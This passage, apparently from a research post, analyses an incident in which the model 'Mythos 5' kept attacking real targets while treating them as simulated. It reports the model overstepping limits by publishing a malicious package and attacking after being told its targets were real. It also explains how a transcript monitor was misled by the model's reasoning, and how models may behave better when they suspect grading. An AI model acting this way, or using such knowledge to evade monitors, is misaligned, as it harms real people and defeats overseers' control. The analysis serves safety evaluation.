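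In its first technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI's later investigation tested this more directly. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged the risk of harm, but in its reasoning it also frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The description a model started with can't excuse an attack it makes after being told that its target is a real person.

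### A belief about the setting

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, uses "evaluation awareness" to mean a system's detection that it is being evaluated. Mythos 5 was right in this sense, because Anthropic was evaluating it, but it wrongly inferred that nothing it interacted with was real. A perfect detector of the thought "this is a test" would have been correct throughout the run, yet it would have given no warning that the model was interacting with a real company.

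A probe that detects the thought "this is simulated" would be closer to what a supervisor needs, but it would still measure what the model represents about its situation. The probe's score depends only on the network's activations, so two copies that receive the same text get the same score, even if one has real tools. Suppose researchers run 100 such pairs and use the score to classify each run as real or simulated. Both runs in a pair get the same label, so exactly 100 of the 200 labels are correct, regardless of how well the probe was trained. If a probe did better on other runs, it would be because the text differed, for example by including an implausible company name.

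Anthropic used two methods to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. The first trains a network to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the network's description contained a sign that the environment was real. The second method measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps". Words of uncertainty scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

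Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the first method sometimes produces made-up content. If the doubts were real, the model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what it believed. But the doubts wouldn't show where the model was, because the internet was real whether or not the activations contained any doubt.

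The model's answers to questions also changed over time, even though it was on the real internet throughout. Soon after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By its 250th action, this had fallen to about 15%. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27% compared with 13%).

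Anthropic also changed what a model took its situation to be by writing the first words of its reasoning, which steers the model through text rather than through activations. It replayed the moment when the internal research model had recognised a real company, and let each replay run for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of unedited replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. It always backed off when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, never when it began with a statement that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time when the opening was neutral. Another Claude model made up the tool results in these replays, so none of the targets was real. The model's behaviour followed the belief that Anthropic had written into its reasoning, even when that belief was false.

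A supervisor who relies on the model's account of its situation can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested this on the Mythos 5 run with one of its monitoring systems, a language model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the reasoning in the transcript that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Somebody had to check the network connection to find out whether the tools were real.

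### When two instances are the same

"The same AI" can mean several things. Two running instances of a model may share weights, input text, the activations computed from that text, or a memory such as a file of notes.

Suppose a model writes a program and an engineer asks the same model to check it for faults. If she adds the request to the end of the conversation, the checker can use the activations stored while the model wrote the program. If the model had planned to insert a fault, those activations might contain some trace of the plan. If she puts new instructions at the top and pastes the old conversation below them, the checker has the same weights and reads the same text, but it computes new activations for all of that text because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. If she gives the checker only the program, the two instances share their weights and the program's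 text. They could still coordinate if both could read and write the same notes.

In Anthropic's experiments, the copies that judged 79% of the results to be real had the same weights as the Mythos 5 that published the package, but they had not spent hundreds of actions trying to publish it. So it would be misleading to say that "Mythos 5" believed the internet was real, or that it didn't, without saying which instance. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session might be a separate agent, at least for beliefs about the current situation.

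Even a single run may not be one instance in every sense. When a conversation becomes too long for a model, software can replace it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The weights stay the same, but the model then works from different text and different activations. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run. The model almost stopped acknowledging possible harm after the first compaction, and the rate of acknowledgment jumped back to about 40% after the second.

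Glukhov argues in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* (2026) that neither a model's behaviour nor its internal structure settles whether it is the same model as another. Testing can prove that two models behave differently, but no finite set of tests can prove that they always behave alike. Structure is too strict a standard, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. If a layer has ten units, an engineer can put them in any of 3,628,800 orders and rearrange the connections to match, and the network will give the same outputs. Glukhov concludes that anyone who calls two models the same should state which differences they are ignoring. A version with its weights rounded to save memory might count as the same model for a hotel but as a different one for a security inspector.

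Exact copies avoid most of these difficulties, because a computer can check that two files of weights are identical. But Glukhov's criteria concern the model's behaviour, structure and training. None of them distinguishes a copy whose tool calls reach a practice program from one whose tool calls reach the hotel's records.

### Whether approval carries over

An approval can carry over to another deployment only if the things it relied on do too. Suppose the hotel tests its model with the practice program and finds that it cancels the right booking every time. If the real tool returns the same text, a copy will write the same calls, so the test is strong evidence of what the model will write, but it doesn't show that the binding is correct. If somebody has connected "cancel_booking" to another hotel's records, the model will cancel a booking at that hotel instead.

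More often, the problem is that the copy reads something different. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 not to touch any system outside its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A short test that ended just after such an instruction would have made the model look much safer than it was in a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

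An approval may also fail to carry over because the tests were harsher than ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its tests as deliberately permissive, with internet access allowed and some safety filters turned off. Anthropic's tests also left out the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with its released models, and it found that those on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two later releases are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Approval of Fable 5.2 would therefore not cover Mythos 5.2, even though their weights match.

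Approval of one set of weights is even weaker evidence about a related model. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the software platform Hugging Face. None of the released Claude models it tested attacked the simulated platform, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs, because researchers had deliberately trained it in ways that encourage cheating on tasks. Companies sometimes want an assessment to cover related models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. A company that sets such a scope has to state which changes in training would end the approval.

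Simulated tests are also harder to interpret if the model suspects they are simulated. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents with simulated tools and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. If they would have stopped in a real setting, the test overstates how dangerous they are. But Mythos 5 had also written that its environment was simulated when it was real, so a model can't be relied on to recognise a real setting.

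A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves better because it suspects someone is grading it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Anthropic's rebuilt tests give some support to the training explanation. The newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were also less likely to do harm. However, these results don't rule out that the newer models thought their surroundings were real but still suspected someone was watching.

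Experience with real tools can supply some of what simulated tests lack. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents, and it recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. The value of such a record depends on people's ability to notice incidents. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's system during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Of the three organisations in the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two by then, and neither had noticed anything.
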